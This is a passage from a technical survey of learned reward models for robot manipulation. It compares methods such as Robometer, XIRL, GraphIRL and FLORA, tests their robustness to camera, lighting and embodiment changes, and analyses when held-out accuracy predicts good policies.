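| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Full Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

A model that tracked only elapsed time would score a perfect 1 in the first column. Adding the comparisons hardly changed that column but raised the ranking score from 0.31 to 0.54, so the version trained only on progress labels had probably learned much more about time than about success. Adding failed attempts and more data helped further. But when Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained a smaller network on the same million episodes without vision-language pretraining, its τ was only 0.01, so the volume and variety of robot data did not make up for the missing pretraining.

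In reinforcement learning on a real robot arm, Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, the success rate was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report that RoboReward often gave the highest score for picking up the wrong object, which is surprising for a model trained on relabelled instructions.

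Robometer has a related fault. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, it could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. Its second kind of comparison, between videos of different tasks, may explain this. Such videos often come from different rooms, so a model can reject the wrong one because it contains no drawer, and it rarely has to identify which of two drawers the instruction refers to.

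### Near misses from the robot's own policy

A gripper one millimetre out of place can look almost the same as one that is about to succeed. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model to compare two images and choose the one that shows more progress. They ran a policy several times from the same starting arrangement and paired images from its successes with images taken at the same moment in its failures. The room, the objects and the elapsed time match, so the model has to rely on differences in what the robot did.

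On eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two methods designed to estimate progress scored 61.0% and 72.1%. The trained critic scored 93.6%, and 91.4% with objects it hadn't seen. A critic trained only on successful runs scored 88.6% overall, but it did 26% worse than the full version when one image came from a failed run.

This supports the data-driven view, but the failures that helped came from the policy that the critic would later judge, and a large general collection may contain few of them. Gemini 3's result is also not evidence of a spurious feature, because nobody changed the background or the camera, and the model may have missed differences that were hard to see.

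### Rewards from video prediction

Another way to learn from large amounts of video is to train a network to predict what comes next. VIPER, a method from 2023, trains a video model on expert behaviour and rewards the robot when the model finds its latest image likely:

$$r_t = \log p(o_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_{t-1})$$

Here $o_t$ is the camera image at step $t$. The method needs no labels, but the probability is computed over every pixel, including those that show the wall, so a new lamp can make an expert's movements look improbable.

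Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, try to restrict the prediction to the task. Their method, DiTaR, learns two codes. First, a network reconstructs later frames from earlier ones, the written instruction and a small code. Because the instruction already describes the task, the code tends to capture what the instruction leaves out, such as lighting. DiTaR then freezes this network and replaces the instruction with a second code, which must recover from the video the information the instruction had supplied. The reward is the change in how well a model predicts this second code.

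The separation may be imperfect, because "close the drawer" also leaves out details that matter, such as how far the drawer still has to move. Still, policies trained with DiTaR succeeded 94.3% of the time on 12 Meta-World tasks, compared with 56.8% for the benchmark's own reward alone. Adding VIPER's reward lowered success to 39.9%. DiTaR had also trained on far more varied video than VIPER, but its success rate was 67.2% without the second code, so variety doesn't seem to account for most of the gain.

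Video models can also replace the robot during training. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained policies on predicted videos and used a vision-language model to classify each video as a success or failure. A policy trained this way can learn actions that succeed in the predicted video but would fail in reality. To reduce this risk, the researchers regenerated each successful video from different random noise and discarded the attempt if the classification changed. This catches errors that vary with the noise but misses consistent ones, such as when the vision-language model always classifies hovering as placing.

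### Changing one thing at a time

A controlled test can separate a spurious feature from ordinary inaccuracy by changing something irrelevant in one execution and checking whether the reward changes. Li and colleagues ran this test on recordings of experts. The table shows the percentage change in average reward (September 2026), first for simulated videos and then for real ones. ReWiND predicts progress from general-purpose visual features, and Diffusion Reward is another video-prediction method.

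| Change | DiTaR | Diffusion Reward | VIPER | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | 24.3 / 4.2 | 42.8 / 32.3 | 44.6 / 10.2 | 59.5 / 60.8 |
| Camera turned by 8 degrees | 28.3 / 4.3 | 44.7 / 34.7 | 40.9 / 16.1 | 55.0 / 30.0 |
| Strong change of lighting | 19.4 / 1.6 | 39.3 / 21.0 | 49.7 / 29.5 | 30.1 / 10.2 |

The robot did the same thing in each pair of videos, so the results are direct evidence that the rewards depend on irrelevant features. ReWiND's result counts particularly against the idea that pretrained vision solves the problem. The test doesn't measure how much harm this dependence causes. If moving the camera lowered every reward by the same amount, the best policy in episodes of fixed length would not change. The change does harm only if it affects the rewards for some behaviours more than others.

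Stability under such changes does not show that a reward is useful, since a constant reward is also stable. *RARM* (2026) added glare, a green tint, a black box and a tilted viewpoint to one successful run, and the estimated progress stayed close to a straight rising line. A reward that tracked only elapsed time would also have passed this test. A convincing evaluation therefore also needs cases where the scene looks the same but the robot has failed.

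In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) train on both harmless edits and edits that change the outcome. They keep the progress label when they edit a successful video to alter the background, add irrelevant objects or hide part of the view. They make the label negative when an edit shows an empty grasp or the wrong object. They also pair each original frame with its harmless edit and label the difference as zero, much like the ties that Crome uses for text. On harmlessly edited videos, predicted progress agreed with the correct order of frames at 0.906 for a version that saw only the frames being scored and 0.958 for one that also saw reference frames (August 2026). However, the reference frames came from matching moments in the unedited video, which a robot doesn't have when it works on a new task.

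Two benchmarks from late 2026 test how reward models respond when the task or its wording changes. In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) keep the video and change the instruction, and separately test new robots and new surroundings. Models trained to grade partial outcomes and single steps were good at matching the video to the instruction, which supports training like RoboReward's. But models that tracked forward progress well often responded poorly when the robot undid its work, and these weaknesses persisted with new robots and in new surroundings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can lead to contradictory rewards for the same trajectory.

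In November 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. They contrasted motion that had an effect with motion that had none, correct destinations with wrong ones, and results that lasted with results that the robot later undid. The best models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones or filter out bad ones, but their scores during an attempt tracked the time elapsed in the video more closely than the robot's progress. RoboReward was good at filtering completed attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress, as might be expected of a model that learned partial progress from clips of successes. In a fourth contrast, the researchers removed the camera view that showed whether the task had succeeded, and no model's output indicated that the view was missing.

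## Rewards learned from other bodies and camera angles

Changes of viewpoint, like hidden outcomes, can mislead a reward model. Zhou and colleagues switched to a random viewpoint every five steps of a perfect simulated run, and the uncorrected score fluctuated drastically although the robot progressed steadily. Some views are also ambiguous. Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AnyviewMeter* that a cube resting on another can look much like a cube standing behind it.

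A learned reward can also depend on the body shown in the video. Filming a person is much easier than steering a robot through a task, so engineers would like to learn rewards from videos of human hands. A reward fitted to such videos may respond to skin and fingers, and would then give a metal gripper a low score however well it did the task. Different bodies also use different strategies. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of putting five pens into a cup. A hand is likely to scoop up all five, while a two-fingered gripper may have to move them one at a time. A reward that compared the two videos second by second would penalize the gripper for being slow.

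### Matching frames between videos

XIRL, short for cross-embodiment inverse reinforcement learning, assumes that successful videos of a task pass through common stages, whatever body performs it. It uses temporal cycle-consistency, a technique from 2019 for aligning videos without labels. A network $\phi$ turns every frame into an embedding. Let $x_t$ be the embedding of frame $t$ in one video and $y_k$ that of frame $k$ in another. Training then makes a round trip between the two videos:

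1. Find the frames of the second video that resemble frame $t$, and average them, giving closer frames more weight: $\tilde y = \sum_k \alpha_k y_k$, with $\alpha_k$ proportional to $\exp(-\lVert x_t - y_k\rVert^2)$.
2. Compare $\tilde y$ with every frame of the first video in the same way, which gives weights $\beta_k$ proportional to $\exp(-\lVert \tilde y - x_k\rVert^2)$.
3. Compute the average frame number at which the trip ends, $\mu = \sum_k \beta_k k$, and add $(\mu - t)^2$ to the loss.

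A small example shows why this loss favours embeddings that record progress through the task. Suppose the first video has five frames, numbered 0 to 4, and the embedding records only whose body is shown. All five frames then have the same embedding, so every trip ends at the average, $\mu = 2$, and the mean loss is $(4+1+0+1+4)/5 = 2$. If the embedding instead records how much of the task is done, on a scale wide enough to separate the frames, each trip ends where it began and the loss is close to zero. Encoding skin colour or the wall doesn't reduce the loss, because they stay the same throughout a video.

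But the loss doesn't remove such features. If an embedding has separate components for progress and the body, the difference between two bodies adds the same amount to every distance between frames of their videos, which cancels when the weights are normalized. A spurious feature that changes as the task progresses also remains. If every demonstrator finishes next to the goal, the demonstrator's position aligns the videos as well as the objects' positions do.

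Once the network is trained, XIRL averages the embeddings of the final frames of all demonstrations to obtain a goal embedding $g$. The reward for a state $s$, seen through the camera, is

$$r(s) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\,\lVert \phi(s) - g\rVert^2$$

where $\kappa$ sets the scale. A leftover body component only lowers the reward by a constant, which is harmless in episodes of fixed length. A new body or scene does damage when it disturbs the components that carry progress.

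Zakka and colleagues tested the reward on a two-dimensional task in which a simulated body sweeps three blocks into a zone. They used four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper with two movable arms. The longest stick could sweep up all the blocks at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111. They trained the embedding on 1,000 demonstrations from each of three bodies, then used the reward to train a policy for the fourth. In all four combinations, policies trained on XIRL's reward learned faster than those trained on three other learned rewards. They also learned at least as fast as policies trained on the true reward, which counts only the blocks inside the zone.

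The reward also transferred from real people to a simulated robot arm that had to push an object. The arm learned faster with an embedding trained only on human videos than with an earlier method that required people to match human frames with robot frames. Zakka and colleagues did not train a policy on a physical robot, but they filmed people moving pens between cups with nine kinds of hand or tool, including tweezers and kitchen tongs. An attempt that left the pens in the first of two cups earned about half the reward of a complete one. All nine kinds were in the training data, so the result shows that the reward can detect an unfinished task, but not that it transfers to a new tool.

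### When some demonstrations fail

Cycle-consistency requires every video to contain the same stages. Suppose a successful video ends with three blocks in the zone and a failed one ends with none. The final frame of the successful video has no counterpart in the failed one, so its round trip can succeed only if some frame of the failed video lies close to it. The easiest way to do this is to match the two final frames, which makes the end of a failed attempt look like success.

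Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested this on the same sweeping task. They made a dataset with equal numbers of attempts that swept in zero, one, two and three blocks. They trained the reward functions on 200 videos from each of three bodies, then trained a policy for the medium stick. XIRL's reward now rose sharply at the end of a failed attempt. The researchers had computed $g$ from genuine goal images, so the error came from the embedding.

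They compared three ways of adding human judgements. X-RLHF learns a reward from pairwise comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula. XIRL-Buckets sorts the videos into 18 groups by quality and applies cycle-consistency only within each group, where the videos are more likely to share stages. XTriplets trains the embedding on rankings of three videos, as RAPL does. The accuracy column gives the share of pairs from 400 test videos that each reward ranked correctly for the medium stick.

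| Reward | Training videos | Judgements | Accuracy | Resulting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | Successes only | None | 0.84 | Consistently pushed in all three blocks |
| XIRL | Mixed | None | 0.75 | Brought no block near the zone |
| X-RLHF | Mixed | 5,000 comparisons | 0.85 | Much better than XIRL on mixed videos |
| XIRL-Buckets | Mixed | About 600 ratings | 0.71 | Slightly worse than X-RLHF |
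| XTriplets | Mixed | Rankings of three, in 4,000 batches of 32 | 0.67 | Poor |

Judgements of quality therefore recovered much of the performance lost because of the failures, but neither X-RLHF nor XIRL-Buckets matched XIRL trained on successes. X-RLHF's reward rose only when blocks entered the zone, and its policies learned to push in as many as possible at once and then do little about the rest. XIRL-Buckets used far fewer labels, so it may be the more promising method. A program produced all the judgements from the true reward, so the study doesn't show how well either method would work if the judgements contained human mistakes.

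The failure of XTriplets is surprising after RAPL's good results. Mattson and colleagues suspect that the mixed data or their simpler measure of distance caused it, since RAPL used optimal transport. *BATCH* (2026) still uses a variant of cycle-consistency, which matches each frame with several neighbours, to align human and robot demonstrations for training a policy directly.

### Replacing the picture with objects

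XIRL's network still receives the whole image, and a large change in appearance can make its rewards inaccurate. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, found that XIRL gave low rewards even to successful episodes when the demonstrations looked very different from the robot's surroundings. In their method, GraphIRL, an object detector draws a box around each object and hand, and the network receives only the corners of the boxes and the distances between their centres. Another network processes every pair of objects, and training again uses cycle-consistency.

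The researchers learned rewards from videos of people and trained a simulated robot arm on them. They then ran the policies on a physical arm, with 15 trials per task:

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a marker | 0.26 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Push a cube to a marker | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Put a peg in a box | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

This is strong evidence that appearance was the obstacle, since both learned rewards used the same alignment loss. The relations between objects also mattered. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the pairwise network with one that processed all the boxes together, success on the simulated pushing task fell from 0.80 to 0.61. Boxes have limits, though, because their corners are positions in the image that move with the camera, and turning a round knob hardly changes its box.

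Tracking points on an object gives more detail. *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards* (2024) rewards a four-fingered robot hand for making the points on an object move as they did in a single human video. The hand learned to open a music box in under an hour of practice, and across four tasks the method did four times as well as the alternatives. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) uses human video to teach a model how the points on an object should move next. The robot improved with ten demonstrations and an hour of real-world training. *GenFlowRL* (2025) gives weaker evidence for physical robots. Its reward, derived from human-hand videos, rose steadily as a robot arm replayed prepared movements on four tasks, but the robot did not learn from it in that test.

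### Five demonstrations and a short program

These point-based rewards compare motions using a formula that an engineer chose. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the formula instead. Their method, FLORA, needs five successful demonstrations and has three parts.

The first part extracts keypoints. Someone marks the relevant regions, such as the gripper, the lid and the box, once for each type of task, either by hand or with a detector. A vision network finds the same regions at the start of every new episode, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. The program then expresses all positions relative to an object instead of the camera or the table. Moving the whole arrangement 10 cm to the left therefore leaves the reward's inputs almost unchanged.

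The second part is a short program that converts the keypoints into a progress value $\phi$ and a guess at the current stage of the task. GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and labels the frames of the demonstrations. A language model writes several candidate programs, and Bayesian optimisation, an efficient way to search over numerical settings, tunes their thresholds and weights. Candidates are scored on agreement with the stage labels, the rank correlation between progress and elapsed time, and the share of steps with a non-negative shaping reward. Three of the demonstrations are used for tuning and two for checking. The language model then writes a new batch based on the best candidates and their errors.

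None of the five demonstrations is a failure, and a program that measured only elapsed time would do well on two of the three scores. FLORA relies on the restriction to short geometric programs to prevent this. When Xu, Sun and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that received the same keypoints, the correlation with time rose from 0.97 to 0.99, but the score for ranking good and bad attempts fell from 0.80 to 0.60. After a change of position, the program's advantage was much smaller (0.57 against 0.52), so it is doubtful that the program explains most of FLORA's resistance to such changes.

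The third part turns progress into a reward by potential shaping, with an addition:

$$R' = R + \gamma\phi(s') - \phi(s) + \gamma\Psi(m') - \Psi(m)$$

Here $R$ is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, $m$ is the highest milestone reached so far, and $\Psi(m)$ is the sum of the bonuses for the milestones up to $m$. Suppose progress runs from 0 to 1, there are four evenly spaced milestones worth 1 each, and $\gamma$ is close to 1. A robot lifts an object, raising progress to 0.8, then drops it, returning progress to 0. Ordinary shaping gives the robot a total of about 0, the same as a robot that never moved. With milestones, the robot keeps 3 points, which makes the partial success easier to learn from.

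### FLORA's results

In simulation, the researchers tested the progress values on eight Meta-World tasks, using ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random attempts per task. They compared the resulting ranking with the one given by the simulator's own detailed reward. The table shows the rank correlation for FLORA and for the best alternative, a version of ReWiND trained on both a large robot dataset and the task's demonstrations.

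| Test | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the demonstrations | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Objects and gripper moved by 40 cm | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Camera turned by 30 degrees | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Objects with new colours and sizes | 0.53 | 0.45 |

FLORA was better in every row, but "invariant" is too strong. Its lead fell from 0.27 to 0.08 when the objects changed, even though keypoints should exclude colour. The cause may be errors in finding or tracking the points, or the program's thresholds may not suit objects of a different size. Policies trained on FLORA's reward succeeded 96% of the time on the four easier tasks. On the four harder ones they succeeded 42% of the time, nearly double the rate of the best alternative.

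On a physical Franka robot arm, FLORA's policies opened a box and inserted a peg in 20 out of 20 trials after 20 minutes of training. ReWiND's managed 8 and 5, but reached 20 on both tasks after 40 minutes. Unscrewing a light bulb was much harder. After an hour, FLORA succeeded in 9 of 20 trials and the alternatives in none. The researchers then reused the box-opening reward without retraining it, and trained new policies for 30 minutes under changed conditions:

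| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box moved by 5 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 10/20 | 20/20 |
| Box moved by 10 cm in each direction | 0/20 | 0/20 | 19/20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 0/20 | 2/20 | 15/20 |
| First new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 18/20 |
| Second new box | 0/20 | 0/20 | 17/20 |

These are the best results for a reward reused on a real robot among this group of methods, though they come from one task with one hinge mechanism.

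Five demonstrations were enough only when they were varied. On a lever-pulling task, FLORA's ranking score after a change of position was 0.92 with demonstrations from the full range of starting positions, 0.71 with half the range, and 0.17 with an eighth. On the original task, narrowing the range hardly changed the score. A program fitted to similar demonstrations can therefore contain a spurious rule about position that nobody notices until the objects move. The score also collapsed, to 0.13, when all five demonstrations were noisy, but not when three were.

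### What the guarantee covers

Xu, Sun and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal for FLORA's shaped reward is also optimal for $R$, and conclude that the design eliminates reward hacking. The proof follows from the potential-shaping theorem, which holds for any potential, so it doesn't show that the keypoints are the right ones. If the program tracked the wrong drawer, the guarantee would still hold, but the program would reward the robot for approaching that drawer. This would slow down learning, and the robot might never discover the right drawer.

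The guarantee also depends on $R$. In the real-robot tests, a classifier supplied the success signal, and if such a classifier accepts the wrong drawer, shaping preserves that mistake too. FLORA learns guidance towards a goal that is identified separately, which is easier than learning the goal itself.

As a third condition, the theorem assumes that the task continues indefinitely with discounting. The negative term $(\gamma-1)\Psi(m)$ at each later step then gradually cancels the agent's milestone bonuses. If an episode stops early, most of the bonus may remain. In the example with four milestones, a policy that always reaches a progress of 0.8 and stops there would collect about 3.8. A policy that finishes the task half the time and otherwise never moves would average 3, even though only the second policy ever succeeds. Training algorithms can correct for this by estimating the value of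 the steps that would have followed the cut-off.

Even with all three conditions met, the shaping can discourage useful behaviour during learning. A robot whose peg has jammed loses progress when it pulls back, which it must do before trying again. If the demonstrations show a table's legs being attached in one order, the program may also score other orders poorly. The tracker can also lose objects that the arm hides from view.

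### Telling the reward model where the camera is

Tu and colleagues give the reward model the camera's position instead of removing the effect of viewpoint. They adapt Robometer to one task at a time and add six numbers to each image patch to describe its line of sight through the room. On a simulated task of picking up a cube, this lowered the average error in predicted progress by 21% for cameras with an unfamiliar field of view. The error fell by 27% for familiar camera angles but only 14% to 15% for angles further from these, so the benefit was not specific to new viewpoints.

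A second camera might reveal something hidden behind the robot's arm, which knowing the first camera's position can't do. Averaging two cameras' scores is a poor way to combine them. For the original Robometer, scores from the best single camera had a correlation of 0.79 with progress, and averaging them with scores from the worst camera cut this to 0.43. Processing both views together reduced the error by 41% to 69% on four simulated tasks, compared with averaging the scores of ordinary fine-tuned models. Most of that gain came from letting the network compare simultaneous images, and a smaller part came from the lines of sight. Tu and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on these scores.

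### When the hand matters

Each method keeps some spurious features out of the learned reward by deciding in advance that certain information is irrelevant. The last column gives examples of when that decision would be wrong.

| Method | What the reward uses | What it treats as irrelevant | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| XIRL | Whole images | Differences that don't follow a common order | Valid ways to do the steps in another order |
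| GraphIRL | Boxes around objects and hands | Colour, texture and detail inside a box | A knob that has turned, or an egg that has cracked |
| Point tracks from human video | Motion of the handled object | The hand | How hard the hand squeezes |
| FLORA | Keypoints on marked regions | Everything outside those regions | A cup that the arm knocks over on the way |

*GORDON* (2026) represents a scene as a graph of objects and explicitly gives extra weight to active objects other than the robot. This suits a task like pushing a cube, where any body that moves the cube correctly has succeeded. But a gripper can carry an egg along exactly the right path while squeezing it almost hard enough to break it, and the egg's motion would not show the excessive force.

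Two studies from November 2026 add terms for the hand back into the reward. *Learning Object-Centric Motion Priors from Human for Robotic Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) rewards a robot hand for moving an object along a predicted path and, separately, for contact. In a grasping test with five objects, removing the path term made learning much slower. Removing the contact term made training unstable and lowered the success rate, so rewarding object motion alone was not enough. *DexDuet* (2026), which trains pairs of robot hands, ties the reward more closely to the human hand. It rewards each robot hand for matching the direction and spread of the human's fingers around the object, and for touching the object in corresponding places.

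Rewarding a robot hand for resembling a human hand can bring back the original problem, because a hand with fewer fingers may need a grip that no person would use, and the reward would penalize that grip. *DexDuet* compares only the fingers that have a counterpart, which avoids penalizing missing fingers but still assumes that the remaining ones should copy the person.

Choosing how to represent relations between objects involves a similar trade-off. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) compares a model given hand-built relations between the gripper and each object with one that learns relations from raw geometry. Only the second can represent an open cup standing next to a laptop, but it can also mix in the geometry of objects irrelevant to the task, which can make it less robust.

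## Does accuracy on held-out data predict the policy that results?

Most researchers who developed these methods report how accurately a reward model ranks or scores held-out examples. This check takes far less compute than training a policy, and advocates of large and varied data use it to choose between reward models. Researchers who study misidentification think that relying on it can lead to the wrong choice.

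The evidence is mixed. Tien and colleagues found that reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than reward models trained on less data, which reached 0.985. But Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of the policy trained on it.

### Two experiments with opposite results

The comparison of 0.995 with 0.985 comes from Tien and colleagues' tests with noisy labels. Their results with perfect labels are also irregular. The table gives each reward model's test accuracy, followed by the true return of the policy trained on it. Lunar Lander is a simulated spacecraft-landing task.

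| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Return when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.939 / −13.3 | 0.962 / −11.9 | 0.966 / −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 0.891 / −153 | 0.960 / −45 | 0.976 / −27 | 129 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.869 / −57 | 0.918 / −68 | 0.928 / −47 | 248 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.921 / −5,496 | 0.937 / −6,272 | 0.943 / −747 | 179 |

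Accuracy rises in all eight steps from left to right, but the return rises in only five. With three training runs per entry, some of the reversals may be due to chance. The Feeding results match what Lee and colleagues would expect, and when Tien and colleagues varied the size of the network, validation accuracy also tended to agree with policy performance. So even the data from Tien and colleagues don't show that accuracy is useless.

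Lee and colleagues used three simulated robot-arm tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. They trained a vision-language model to predict a progress score from 1 to 5 for a whole episode, with the correct scores calculated from the simulator's reward. They saved copies of the model before this training and at several stages during it, and measured each copy's average error on held-out episodes. They then used each copy to train a policy until the policy stopped improving.

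| | Tien and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the reward model | Short list of measurements | Video of the episode |
| Reward during policy training | At every step | One score per episode |
| Starting policy | None, trained from scratch | Trained on demonstrations |
| Known irrelevant inputs | Yes, such as joint velocities | None planted |
| Reward models compared | All fully trained | From untrained to fully trained |
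| Shift away from the reward's data | Measured, often large | Not measured |

The starting policy probably matters a lot. Lee and colleagues used a diffusion policy, a network trained on demonstrations that turns random noise into an action in several steps. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the noise fed into this network, so the robot could choose only among actions the network would produce. A network trained this way is unlikely to produce anything like the Reacher arm's endless spinning.

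Scoring whole episodes also limits the damage from reward errors. A per-step reward can wrongly reward a spinning arm at every step, whereas an episode score can't exceed 5 however long the robot exploits a mistake. Errors still mattered in Lee and colleagues' tests. Policies did much worse when the model was trained to predict only success or failure than when it was trained to predict progress scores, even though policies trained on the simulator's true success signal did well. One likely reason is that a wrong success label reverses the whole reward, while a wrong progress score may be off by only one point.

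Finally, a correlation depends on the range of reward models in the comparison. A model that has never seen the task will usually produce a worse policy than one that has, and the two are easy to tell apart by accuracy. Tien and colleagues' puzzling pair differed in accuracy by one percentage point, near the top of the scale. Both findings can be true, but Tien and colleagues' matters more to an engineer choosing between two finished reward models.

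### When low error guarantees low regret

Fluri and colleagues (2024) argue on theoretical grounds in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that low training error does not guarantee low regret. A short calculation shows when low training error is enough.

Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data that consists of action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there, known as its occupancy measure. The expected error of the learned reward $\hat r$ is

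$$\varepsilon = \sum_{s,a} D(s,a)\,\lvert \hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)\rvert$$

Let $K_\pi$ be the largest value of $\mu_\pi(s,a)/D(s,a)$. The average reward of $\pi$ per step then differs between $\hat r$ and $r$ by at most $K_\pi\varepsilon$. As in EPIC's regret bound, this gap counts for both the policy $\hat\pi$ that training selects and the best policy $\pi^*$, so

$$\text{regret} \le (K_{\hat\pi} + K_{\pi^*})\,\varepsilon$$

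If the data include every state-action pair, $K$ can't exceed one divided by the rarest pair's share of the data, and a small enough error guarantees a good policy. But for any fixed error, however small, some dataset contains a state so rare that a disastrous mistake there stays within that error.

Suppose a delivery robot ends each trip in one of four places, and engineers have trained two reward models, X and Y:

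| Place | Share of the data | True reward | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger | 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hallway | 30% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Doorway | 29.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Stairwell | 0.1% | −1 | 2 | −1 |

X has an expected error of 0.003 and correctly ranks 99.7% of pairs of trips that end in different places. Y has an error of 0.06 and ranks only 72.8% correctly, because it confuses the hallway with the doorway. Yet the best policy under X always goes to the stairwell, which gives a regret of 2, while the best policy under Y always goes to the charger. The bound on regret for X is about 3 because $K$ is 1,000 for the stairwell policy and 2.5 for the charger policy. The error would have to be below 0.0001 to guarantee a regret below 0.1.

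Testing is unlikely to reveal the flaw. Tien and colleagues built their test pairs from 60 episodes. A random set of trips of the same size would include no stairwell 94% of the time, and X would then have perfect accuracy.

The better choice depends on how strongly the robot optimises. Suppose it draws $N$ trips at random from the data and takes the one with the highest learned reward:

| Trips to choose from | Average true reward with X | Average true reward with Y |
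|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.26 | 1.00 |
| No limit | −1.00 | 1.00 |

With four trips, the more accurate model is slightly better. With a thousand, it is worse than choosing at random.

Tien and colleagues' larger networks show the same kind of reversal. On the reward's training data, a larger network had an EPIC distance of 0.210 from the true reward, compared with 0.233 for a smaller one. On the states visited during policy training, the larger network was further from the true reward, at 0.707 compared with 0.598. Held-out data resemble the training data, so they would favour the larger network. Larger faults can still show up on held-out data. When the researchers hid the food inputs in the Feeding task, the distance on the training data rose from 0.165 to 0.684.

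### What regularisation changes

If the danger lies in rare states, one remedy is to penalize the policy for visiting them more often than some trusted base policy does. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, work out how large the penalty must be. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the learned and true rewards on the base policy's states and actions, which should be high if the reward model does well on held-out data from that policy. Let $J$ be a policy's average true reward, $\hat J$ its average learned reward, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy $\pi_0$. Then

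$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_{\pi_0}} - 1\right]$$

The left side is the true improvement, which nobody can observe. The right side is the apparent improvement minus a penalty that grows as the policy diverges from the base policy.

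For model X, with the data as the base policy, $\rho$ is 0.98. Always going to the stairwell has a predicted improvement of 3.34 standard deviations but a penalty of 6.35. Always going to the charger has a predicted improvement of 1.21 and a penalty of 0.25. The policy that maximizes the right side goes to the charger 98% of the time and to the stairwell 2%, and averages 0.97 instead of −1. The reward model is as wrong as before, but its high held-out accuracy is informative again. Lee and colleagues' method may have had a similar effect by keeping the robot close to its demonstrations.

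The theorem guarantees no improvement if the right side never rises above zero, and it doesn't apply to a policy that enters states the base policy never visits. Setting the penalty correctly also requires $\rho$, which depends on the true reward.

Chatbot training usually applies a KL penalty to the choice of actions instead. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can give a similar guarantee in tasks with many steps, because small changes in each action can add up to a very different outcome. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step ended with blood glucose far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy come to the same thing. The table gives median true rewards over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method:

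| | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

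All four rewards correlated with the true reward at the start, but without a penalty every policy ended up far worse than the base policy. Only the chatbot's reward was learned, so the other rows are evidence about optimisation rather than reward learning. The pandemic row shows that staying near a mediocre base policy rules out most of the possible improvement.

Tien and colleagues' penalty failed, perhaps because its classifier stayed fixed and the policy could learn to fool it. Laidlaw and colleagues keep retraining their classifier on the current policy's behaviour.

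### Benchmarks for chatbots

For text, researchers can download dozens of reward models and test whether the most accurate ones produce the best policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy quality, and similarly accurate reward models produced different policies.

Whether accuracy predicts the resulting policy depends on how the chatbot uses the reward, as it does for the delivery robot. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether reward models can pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. But a set of 16 answers rarely includes the extreme cases that strong optimisation finds.

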